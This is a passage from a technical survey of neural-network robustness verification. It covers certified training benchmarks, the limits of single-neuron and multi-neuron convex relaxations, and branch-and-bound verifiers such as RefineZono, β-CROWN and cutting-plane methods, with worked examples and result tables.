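| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| TAPS or its small-box variant | 77.1% / 64.2% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

At 8/255, eight years of work have added about half a percentage point to the certified accuracy of well-tuned IBP. Even that gain may be chance, because CC-Dist averaged 35.05% over six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus half a point. SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reached 40.4% at this radius but only 56.9% at 2/255. Progress is clearer at the small radii, especially in accuracy on unaltered images.

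Differences in tuning can be as large as differences between methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for good settings and compared methods over a range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, they improved both accuracies for MTL-IBP by about two points over earlier results, which probably puts its certified accuracy above AD-CERT's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than a point in both. They also found that gradually raising the weight of the box loss was important for IBP. Gowal and colleagues had done this, but later work had dropped it.

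Kaulen and colleagues warn that researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When they repeated their CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, every method did worse on the test set. The published records therefore somewhat overestimate performance on new images, although each certificate remains valid.

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 83.3% of these correctly, but a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 12.8% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. For CNN7, the closest comparison is with AD-CERT's adversarially trained teachers, whose accuracy on unaltered images was 88.7% at 2/255 and 73.6% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 46.8% on TinyImageNet. By this comparison, certified training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 points at 2/255 and 20 points at 8/255, and on TinyImageNet by 7 points.

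Training for certification lowers accuracy more on harder data. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues' ordinary network was correct on 51.2% of images. Their IBP network was correct on 16.0% and certified on 6.1% at radius 1/255. CC-Dist later averaged 28.6% correct and 14.1% certified. Some of the lost accuracy may come from limits on what networks analysed with boxes can express.

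### Larger distortion or easier analysis

Certified training makes the true minimum distortion larger for most images than ordinary training does. Gowal and colleagues' MNIST results prove this for their networks. On the ordinary network, PGD found a misclassified input within distance 0.3 for 99.6% of the test images, while on the IBP network at most 8.05% can have one.

The comparison with adversarial training gives a different answer. Melis and colleagues tested teachers and AD-CERT networks with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks.

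| Benchmark | Teacher: withstood attack | AD-CERT: withstood attack | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.8% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.4% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.0% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.2% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

On every dataset except MNIST, the teachers withstood more attacks, yet the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Almost all of the gain in certified accuracy over adversarial training therefore seems to come from making networks easier to verify. Adversarial training had already increased the distances that attacks need, and certified training slightly reduced that increase but made proofs possible. *CTBENCH* found that certified networks have sparser activations, which fits this account, since a neuron that stays off throughout the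 ball adds no error to the bounds.

Ten images is a small sample, and some teachers are easier to verify than others. On the first 500 test images, CC-Dist's teachers had certified accuracies of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 17.4% on TinyImageNet, compared with 64.4% and 32.6% for the networks trained from them. The attack figures also give only an upper limit on true robustness. AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network is robust at 2/255 on between 65.1% and 68.4% of the test images. CC-Dist's teacher withstood attacks on 73.3%, but so few images were certified that its true robustness could be well below the certified network's.

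## The limit on convex relaxations, 2019 to 2026

Certified training changes a network until loose bounds are good enough, but a network that is already fixed needs tighter bounds. On the two-neuron example, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN all certify a radius of $1/3$, although $r_0$ is $1/2$. Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method of this kind can do better than one particular linear program, and then used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how good its bounds are.

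### The best single-neuron relaxation

A verifier in their framework keeps the weight matrices exact and replaces each activation $y = \sigma(t)$ by two inequalities,

$$\underline{\sigma}(t) \le y \le \overline{\sigma}(t), \qquad l \le t \le u,$$

where the lower function is convex and the upper one concave. It then looks for the smallest margin that these inequalities permit. Two parallel lines give Fast-Lin and DeepZ, and a separate slope for the lower line gives CROWN and DeepPoly. The tightest choice is the largest convex function below the ReLU and the smallest concave function above it, which together form Ehlers's triangle. The best bound in the framework therefore comes from a linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron, if the ranges $l$ and $u$ also come from such programs.

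α-CROWN can beat a linear program that uses ranges from a quick method, but it can't beat this one. Each range that α-CROWN computes is at best the range that the linear program for that neuron would give.

The dual methods face the same limit. Wong and Kolter took the dual of the relaxed problem, which has the same optimum as the relaxed problem itself. In 2018 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues had instead taken the dual of the original problem, with its ReLUs intact, and this looked like a way around the relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that it leads to the same number. With a multiplier $\mu$ for a neuron's input and $\lambda$ for its output, the dual contains the term

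$$\min_{l \le t \le u}\ \mu t - \lambda \max(0, t).$$

This is the minimum of a linear function over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the convex hull of the graph is the triangle.

### How far the best bound falls short

Computing the optimal bound requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each rival class. Salman and colleagues estimated that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take one machine about eleven days, so they used a cluster of 1,000 machines. They studied minimum distortion on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ distances for some of the MNIST networks.

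| Network | Training | Wong and Kolter's bound | Optimal linear program | Attack | Attack ÷ optimal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| Small convolutional | Certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| Deeper convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0061 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 | 4.9 |
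| 9 hidden layers of 500 | Ordinary | 0.0126 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 2.7 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack distance was 1.5 to 2 times the certified bound, compared with 1.5 to 5 times on MNIST without certified training. For the networks in the table, the optimal program raised Wong and Kolter's bound by 5% to 43%, but most of the gap between the bound and the attack distance remained. On the deeper convolutional network, the ratio of attack distance to bound fell only from 7.1 to 4.9.

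An attack can miss the nearest adversarial example, so these ratios may overstate how loose the bounds are. A second experiment avoids this problem by using MIPVerify, with a limit of one hour per query. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained normally, and the radius was 0.02. MIPVerify showed that between 10.2% and 13.5% of the MNIST test images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within that distance. The optimal linear program left 26.4% of the images unproved, and Wong and Kolter's method left 35.1%. At least 12.9% of the images are therefore robust, but no method in the framework can prove it. For an adversarially trained network of the same shape at radius 0.1, this share is at least 27%, while after certified training it is under 3%.

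Salman and colleagues attribute this looseness to two things. Unstable neurons add errors that later layers enlarge, and the triangles leave out the constraints between neurons in the same layer. The framework does not cover exact solvers, methods that bound the Lipschitz constant, or relaxations that treat several neurons together.

### Two neurons at a time

In the two-neuron example, adding the inequality $a + b \le 2\epsilon$ to the separate ranges of $a$ and $b$ limits the rival's score $\max(0,a) + \max(0,b)$ to $2\epsilon$, whichever neurons are on. Because this bound is linear in the neurons' outputs and holds in every case, it also holds on the convex hull of all the cases. The joint hull of the two neurons therefore certifies the exact radius of $1/2$, as general polyhedra do.

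A method called k-ReLU does this for $k$ neurons at a time. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced it in 2019 with an illustration that uses the same diamond of pairs $(a, b)$, at $\epsilon = 1$. For general $\epsilon$, the joint hull adds the inequality

$$\max(0,a) + \max(0,b) \ \le\ \frac{a+b}{2} + \epsilon.$$

The joint inequality follows from $\max(0,a) = (a + |a|)/2$ and the bound $|a| + |b| \le 2\epsilon$ inside the diamond. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives the same inequality with $2\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. The joint inequality also helps with other queries on the same layer. For example, if a later neuron adds the first output to twice the second, then at $\epsilon = 1$ the triangles limit the sum to 5, while the joint hull limits it to 4, the true maximum.

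For each layer, k-ReLU works as follows.

1. Run DeepPoly to find the range of every neuron's input.
2. Divide the unstable neurons into groups of $k$, putting those with the largest triangles together.
3. For each group, use DeepPoly to bound every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. For two neurons these are bounds on $\pm a$, $\pm b$ and $\pm a \pm b$.
4. Intersect the resulting polyhedron with each of the $2^k$ on-off patterns, and compute the convex hull of all the pieces.
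5. Add the inequalities that describe the hull to the linear program, and use it to tighten the bounds that follow.

The third step produces $3^k - 1$ inequalities, which is 8 for pairs and 26 for triples. The fourth step takes the most time, because computing each convex hull can take time exponential in $k$. Singh and colleagues compute the hull directly only for pairs and triples. For a larger group, they compute the hulls of all its smaller subsets and intersect them, so a group of five needs the hulls of ten triples. Enclosing a whole layer of $n$ unstable neurons in one hull would require combining $2^n$ polyhedra.

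They measured the gain on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.015, by the volume of the smallest box around the computed outputs. The volume was $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ with triangles, $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ with pairs and $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ with triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, its sides were on average only about 5 times shorter with pairs than with triangles, and about 8 times shorter with triples.

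### Approximate and partial versions

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact convex hulls with approximations that take less computation, and extended the approach to any activation function. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a realistic network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

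Treating only a few neurons jointly takes less computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose two or three neurons from a single layer and keep single-neuron bounds everywhere else. They choose these neurons by estimating how much the network's output range would narrow if each neuron's state were known. For each sum of the chosen neurons with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, their program computes a bound in every combination of states and keeps the weakest. Sums with only one neuron add nothing, so $d$ neurons need $3^d - 2d - 1$ coefficient patterns, which is 4 for a pair and 20 for a triple.

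Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, a complete verifier that splits neurons when its bounds do not settle a query. Marabou receives the joint bounds only once, before the first split. Each query had a time limit of 235 minutes. The table shows how many queries Marabou settled with each kind of initial bound. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

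| MNIST network | Queries | DeepPoly alone | Two or three neurons jointly | Nearly all neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

On most of the networks, computing joint bounds for nearly all neurons took so long that few queries finished. On the network in the third row, the computation finished and the bounds settled every query. More joint bounds are thus better when there is time to compute them. On easy queries, the additional step only made Marabou slower. All six networks are small and fully connected, so the results provide little evidence about convolutional networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

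### Joint bounds for Euclidean changes

Semidefinite relaxations also treat neurons jointly. They rewrite each ReLU as quadratic constraints and then relax all the products of variables at once. Salman and colleagues note that neither the semidefinite nor the triangle relaxation is always tighter than the other. With a single neuron per layer, for example, the triangle relaxation can be tighter. Semidefinite programs are also slow to solve. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take prohibitive amounts of computation on networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

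Their main use is for $\ell_2$ changes, where separate ranges lose the most precision. The corners of the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. In the two-neuron example, an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ sends $(a, b)$ into a disc of radius $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. Triangles based on the separate ranges certify a radius of only 0.414. But $|a| + |b|$ is at most $2\epsilon$ inside the disc, so the joint inequality from the diamond still holds and gives the exact radius, $1/2$.

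Chiu and colleagues bring such constraints into linear bound propagation. The 2025 version of their method enclosed each layer's values in an ellipsoid whose axes had to align with the individual neurons. A weight matrix usually rotates an ellipsoid, so an aligned ellipsoid that encloses the rotated one can be much too wide in some directions. The new version keeps the rotated shape and adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to fit it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants, it improved certified accuracy for $\ell_2$ changes by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

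### What networks can express under each relaxation

Many different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to analyse than others, so choosing the network as well as the relaxation might avoid the limit. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have at least one network for which a given relaxation computes the exact output range on every box of inputs. They considered continuous piecewise-linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. For functions of one input, the answers were as follows.

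| Relaxation | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Whole layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ separates the first two rows. For $x$ between −1 and 1, a box gives each term the range 0 to 1 and the sum the range 0 to 2. The upper edges of the two triangles are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1, the true maximum. Boxes can handle monotone functions because a network can build such a function from steps that all rise in the same direction, so every term reaches its maximum at the same end of the interval.

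Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that box analysis cannot prove. They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer: given any radius below 1, there is a set of points at distance 2 from each other such that box analysis cannot prove that any such network classifies them robustly at that radius. The required number of points grows in proportion to one divided by the radius. By contrast, a 2020 theorem by the same researchers states that for every continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some network has box bounds within that error of the function's true bounds. Box analysis can therefore give good approximations even though it cannot be exact, but the theorem does not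 help to find such a network by training.

With two inputs, exactness fails for every single-neuron relaxation, even on the function $\max(x, y)$. The obvious network computes it as $y + \max(0, x - y)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the difference $x - y$ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows

$$y + \frac{(x - y) + 1}{2} = \frac{x + y + 1}{2},$$

which reaches $3/2$ at the point $(1,1)$. The true maximum is 1.

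Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite network avoids this error. A finite network divides its inputs into finitely many linear regions, so some point on the diagonal $x = y$ has a small neighbourhood in which every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. The unstable neurons there all depend on the same quantity, $x - y$. Merging them layer by layer into a single ReLU gives a network whose triangle bounds are at least as tight as the original's. After the neighbourhood is shifted and rescaled, this merged network must be $y + \max(0, x-y)$ to match the maximum at a few points. Its bounds are inexact, so the original network's bounds are inexact too.

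The failure is surprising because the exact range of the maximum over a box is easy to compute by evaluating the function at two corners. But the theorem requires exact ranges on every box, while a robustness proof needs only a positive margin around particular images, so the theorem does not set an upper limit on certified accuracy.

Relaxing neurons jointly can bound the maximum exactly if the group includes the right neurons. k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, and this network has only one, so k-ReLU gives $3/2$ too. A hull that also includes the stable neuron carrying $y$ adds the inequality $\max(0, x-y) \le 1 - y$, which makes the bound exact.

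### Why enclosing a whole layer is not enough

For a network with one hidden layer, a convex hull around all the neurons always gives exact bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that the bounds may not be exact with more layers. The paper considers the tightest possible layerwise relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs. This relaxation takes far too much computation for large networks, and no practical layerwise method is tighter.

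Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

and the rest of the network computes

$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. The two expressions inside the ReLUs add up to $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. So when both neurons are on, $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. When only one is on, its output can be as high as 2 and the other is zero. The possible pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ thus form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes that extend along the axes to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The output $f$ is never below 1 on this set.

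The input $(-1,-1)$ produces the tip $(2,0)$, and $(-1,1)$ produces $(0,2)$. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where $f = 0$. The hull of the first layer therefore includes this point, although no input produces it.

Later layers can't remove it. A layerwise relaxation only relates the values in adjacent layers, and the constraints for each layer must be sound for every point that the previous layer's shape contains. They must therefore accept $(1,1)$ as an input and 0 as its result. If $f_1$ is the first part of a network and $f_2$ the rest, the general statement is

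$$\text{computed lower bound} \ \le\ \min_{u\, \in\, \text{conv}(f_1(X))} f_2(u),$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and conv denotes the convex hull. In the example the computed bound is at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. If a classifier's margin were $f - 1/2$, it would be at least $1/2$ on the whole square, yet no layerwise convex relaxation could prove it positive.

The error has no upper limit, because multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant. This result is weak on its own, since the true outputs grow by the same factor. Mao and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for any factor $T$, some network has a computed output range at least $T$ times as wide as the true range. In their construction, the first part of the network maps all inputs onto a bent line. The second part stays close to zero on that line but rises steeply next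 to it, inside the line's convex hull.

Enclosing several consecutive layers in one hull doesn't solve the problem either. One can separate the two parts of the network with layers that merely copy their inputs, adding enough of them that no group of layers reaches from one part to the other. The relaxation then still includes the point $(1,1)$. This works even if a group may span a fixed share of the network's depth, such as 90%. Only a hull around the entire network is always exact, and finding that hull includes solving the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier and have formalised all their proofs in the proof checker Lean. Like the hardness theorems for exact verification, the result concerns specially constructed networks and does not determine how large the error is on trained ones.

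### Adding neurons or dividing the input

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make the layerwise hull exact. The first adds neurons that leave the network's function unchanged. If the true output ranges from $p$ to $q$, one can append

$$c(y) = p + \max(0,\ y - p) - \max(0,\ y - q),$$

which returns $y$ unchanged for every output that the network really produces. The first ReLU's output always exceeds the second's by at least 0 and at most $q - p$. These are linear inequalities, so they survive in the joint hull, and the final bounds are exactly $p$ and $q$ however loose the bounds on $y$ were. Separate triangles don't give this guarantee. When the computed range of $y$ extends beyond both $p$ and $q$, they allow the first ReLU to output zero at $y = p$ while the second outputs a positive number, which puts the result below $p$.

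This construction is useless as an algorithm because it requires the exact answer in advance, but it proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function, with any number of inputs, has a network that the layerwise hull bounds exactly over a given region. This does not hold for the triangle relaxation, and the maximum of two inputs is a counterexample. Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training with joint relaxations might therefore find better networks than training with single-neuron relaxations, but they did not test this.

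The second remedy divides the input set into convex pieces and bounds each piece separately, as branch and bound does. The layerwise hull is exact on a piece if the values entering each layer of ReLUs form a convex set. In the example, three pieces are enough.

| Part of the input square | Possible $(u_1, u_2)$ | Smallest $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | $u_1 = 0$, $u_2$ from 0 to 2 | 1 |
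| Second neuron off | $u_2 = 0$, $u_1$ from 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Both neurons on | triangle with $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$ | 1 |

None of these pieces contains the point $(1,1)$, and the smallest of the three bounds is the true minimum. Some neurons in the second hidden layer are still unstable on the first two pieces, but this does not loosen the bounds because the hull encloses that whole layer at once.

Mao and colleagues proved that the layerwise hull never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation and sometimes needs far fewer. For a network that computes the maximum of $d$ inputs one comparison at a time, the hull is exact without any division, whereas a search with DeepPoly needs $2^{d-1}$ pieces, or 512 for ten inputs. The comparison assumes that the search must find exact bounds and that the single-neuron version divides a piece until every neuron in it is stable. A verifier that only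 has to prove a positive margin can stop much earlier, so the advantage in practice may be smaller. Each piece also takes longer to process with the layerwise hull, and Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

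## Splitting unstable neurons, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, verifiers combined linear bound propagation more closely with exact search. They used fast bounds where these were tight enough and exact reasoning about individual neurons elsewhere.

### RefineZono

In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) used solvers to tighten DeepZ's zonotopes. Their verifier, RefineZono, runs DeepZ layer by layer and uses a solver to narrow the neurons' input ranges before it encloses each layer of ReLUs. A narrower range gives a smaller parallelogram, and a neuron whose range no longer contains zero needs none.

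Exact ranges become harder to compute with depth, because the mixed-integer program for a neuron must include every earlier layer. RefineZono therefore uses mixed-integer programs in the early layers and the triangle linear program in later ones. It also limits the solver's time, to about a second per neuron on the fully connected MNIST networks. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound on the optimum, so the time limit reduces precision but not soundness. RefineZono gives the most time to neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights. When the team reversed this ranking on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono could no longer prove robustness for two of the images it had proved before.

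In the paper's small example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the second layer receives

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) - 1.$$

DeepZ gives a lower bound of −1.5, while the mixed-integer program finds the true minimum, −1. Using this tighter range and a linear program in the next layer, RefineZono proves a robustness property that DeepZ alone cannot.

The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier proved robust.

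| Network | $\ell_\infty$ radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | Mean time, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 194 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 826 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 748 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons, DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 193 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 100 | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 765 s |

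DeepPoly took less than a second per image on the fully connected networks, so RefineZono's gains required much more computing time. RefineZono analyzed the larger convolutional network faster than the smaller one because certified training had left few neurons to refine.

On small networks, RefineZono can also pass its ranges to a complete mixed-integer search. For an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, this took 28 seconds per image on average, compared with 123 seconds when the ranges came from interval arithmetic. For one hard ACAS Xu property, the team instead cut the input region into 6,300 pieces and verified each separately. That took 227 seconds in total, less than a quarter of the previous best time.

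### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is a standard optimisation technique that cuts a query into pieces and bounds each one. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues showed that Reluplex, Planet and several other complete verifiers are special cases of it. They had outlined the idea in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017).

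1. Start a list of cases that contains only the original query.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If there is one, stop and return it.
4. If the search finds none, choose an unstable neuron and add two cases to the list, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
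5. Repeat from step 2. An empty list means that the network is robust on the whole ball.

Every input in the ball belongs to at least one case, so the smallest bound among the cases is a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. The algorithm always ends, because a linear program solves any case that fixes every neuron.

Verifiers differ in how they bound a case and how they divide it. Reluplex limits an unstable neuron's output only by the constant $u$, whereas Planet uses the slanted upper edge of the triangle. Some verifiers divide the input region instead of splitting neurons. This narrows the ranges in every layer and never produces an empty case. It works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but in an image, halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds barely changes the bound. Charon, the verifier by Anderson and colleagues, uses the point where a failed attack came closest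 to succeeding to decide where to divide the region. It solved 16.6 times as many of their benchmark problems as Reluplex did.

In the two-neuron example, where $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, splitting gives these bounds on the rival's score.

| Case | Upper bound on the rival's score |
|---|---|
| No split | $3\epsilon$ |
| $a \ge 0$ | $3\epsilon$ |
| $a \le 0$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| $a \ge 0$, $b \ge 0$ | $2\epsilon$ |
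| $a \ge 0$, $b \le 0$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| $a \le 0$, $b \ge 0$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| $a \le 0$, $b \le 0$ | $0$ |

Splitting on $a$ alone doesn't help. When $a \ge 0$ its neuron outputs exactly $a$, but the other neuron still has the upper edge $b/2 + \epsilon$, and

$$a + \frac{b}{2} + \epsilon = \frac{3x_1 + x_2}{2} + \epsilon$$

reaches $3\epsilon$ at the corner $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$. The certified radius therefore stays at $1/3$. Splitting on both neurons lowers the worst bound to $2\epsilon$, which certifies every radius below $1/2$. In practice three cases are enough, since the case $a \le 0$ needs no second split.

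If neither half of a split leads to a proof, both must be split again, so the number of cases can double each time. Consider a network made of $n$ separate copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, whose margin is 1 minus the average of the rivals' scores. Its $r_0$ is still $1/2$. At radius 0.4, the upper bound on each rival's score is 1.2 before splitting and 0.8 once splitting has settled that copy, so the lower bound on the margin is positive only in cases where more than half of the copies are settled. Settling a copy triples the number of cases, so a search that settles one copy at a time ends with $3^6 = 729$ cases for ten copies, 177,147 for twenty, and more than $10^{24}$ for a hundred.

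### Split constraints without a solver

CROWN's backward pass bounds a case much faster than a linear program does, but it can't fully account for a split. It treats the split neuron as linear, then minimises over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that a split may therefore leave the bounds unchanged. The backward pass also cannot detect that a case is empty, so the verifier that Xu and colleagues built around α-CROWN still needed a linear-programming solver to be complete.

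*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a solver by using Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to turn a constraint into a term of the function being minimised. Suppose a case requires a neuron's input $z$ to be at most zero. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the term $\beta z$ is never positive within the case, so adding it to a lower bound on the margin gives another valid lower bound there. Outside the case, the term is positive when $\beta > 0$ and raises the function being minimised, so the minimum over the whole ball may rise. If the case requires $z \ge 0$, the term is $-\beta z$.

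In the backward pass, each layer gets one extra term:

$$A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)} W^{(k)} D^{(k-1)} + \beta^{(k-1)} S^{(k-1)}.$$

Here $\beta^{(k-1)}$ is a row of multipliers. The diagonal matrix $S^{(k-1)}$ has −1 for each neuron the case fixes as on, 1 for each it fixes as off, and 0 for the rest. The last hidden layer gets the same kind of term, and the dual norm gives the minimum over the ball as before.

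Around the usual starting point, the two-neuron example doesn't need the multipliers, because the worst inputs already satisfy the constraints. They matter for the ball of radius 0.15 around $(0.2, 0)$, where $a$ and $b$ both range from −0.1 to 0.5. In the case $a \le 0$, only the second neuron can lower the margin, and its upper edge is $\frac{5}{6}(b + 0.1)$. Adding $\beta a$ gives

$$1 - \tfrac{5}{6}(b + 0.1) + \beta a = \tfrac{11}{12} + \left(\beta - \tfrac{5}{6}\right)x_1 + \left(\beta + \tfrac{5}{6}\right)x_2.$$

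The minimum over the ball is $0.5 + 0.2\beta$ up to $\beta = 5/6$, and $0.75 - 0.1\beta$ beyond it. With $\beta = 0$, this is CROWN's bound of 0.5. The best multiplier, $\beta = 5/6$, raises the bound to $2/3$, which is still below the true minimum of 0.7.

The case with both neurons off is empty, because $a + b = 2x_1$ is at least 0.1 in this ball. With the multiplier $\beta$ on both constraints, the bound is $1 + 0.1\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. No input can have a margin larger than every number, so this proves that the case is empty.

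Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed neuron ranges, the best slopes $\alpha$ and multipliers $\beta$ give exactly the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN searches for the slopes and multipliers by gradient ascent and can stop at any step.

The next table compares β-CROWN with earlier verifiers on two CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit. The results for the earlier verifiers come from their own developers, so hardware may explain part of the difference in time. FSB is a different rule for choosing which neurons to split.

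| Verifier | Mean time, base network | Timeouts | Mean time, deep network | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,368 s | 36% | 2,751 s | 39% |
| Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN | 695 s | 17% | 106 s | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's rule | 226 s | 6% | 6.1 s | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB's rule | 118 s | 3% | 5.7 s | 0% |

On the base network, β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule was ten times faster than BaBSR, even though it examined about 510,000 cases per query and BaBSR examined about 1,000.

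Splitting under a time limit also proved more images robust than tighter relaxations. On a small convolutional MNIST network, DeepPoly proved 15.8% of 1,000 images robust, the multi-neuron method PRIMA 59.8%, and the splitting method β-CROWN 72.7%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. On another MNIST network, a semidefinite relaxation proved 43.4% of images robust at more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% at 21 seconds per image.

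### Cutting planes

Splitting is a slow way to establish that two neurons cannot both reach their maximum. A single joint inequality, like the one k-ReLU adds in the two-neuron example, can be enough. Optimisers call such an inequality a cutting plane, because it cuts away part of a relaxation without removing any real solution. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which gives every cutting plane a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for split constraints. With a multiplier of 1 on k-ReLU's inequality, the two ReLU terms cancel:

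$$1 - \max(0,a) - \max(0,b) + \left(\max(0,a) + \max(0,b) - \frac{a+b}{2} - \epsilon\right) = 1 - x_1 - \epsilon \ \ge\ 1 - 2\epsilon.$$

This certifies every radius below $1/2$ without splitting. In the network made of copies, one cutting plane per copy would replace the whole search.

GCP-CROWN takes its cutting planes from a general mixed-integer solver, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives them from cases that the search has already proved. Let $d_i$ be the on-off variable of neuron $i$ in the mixed-integer encoding. If a case has a proof, a counterexample must differ from it in at least one neuron, which means

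$$\sum_{i\ \text{on}} d_i - \sum_{i\ \text{off}} d_i \ \le\ (\text{number of neurons on}) - 1,$$

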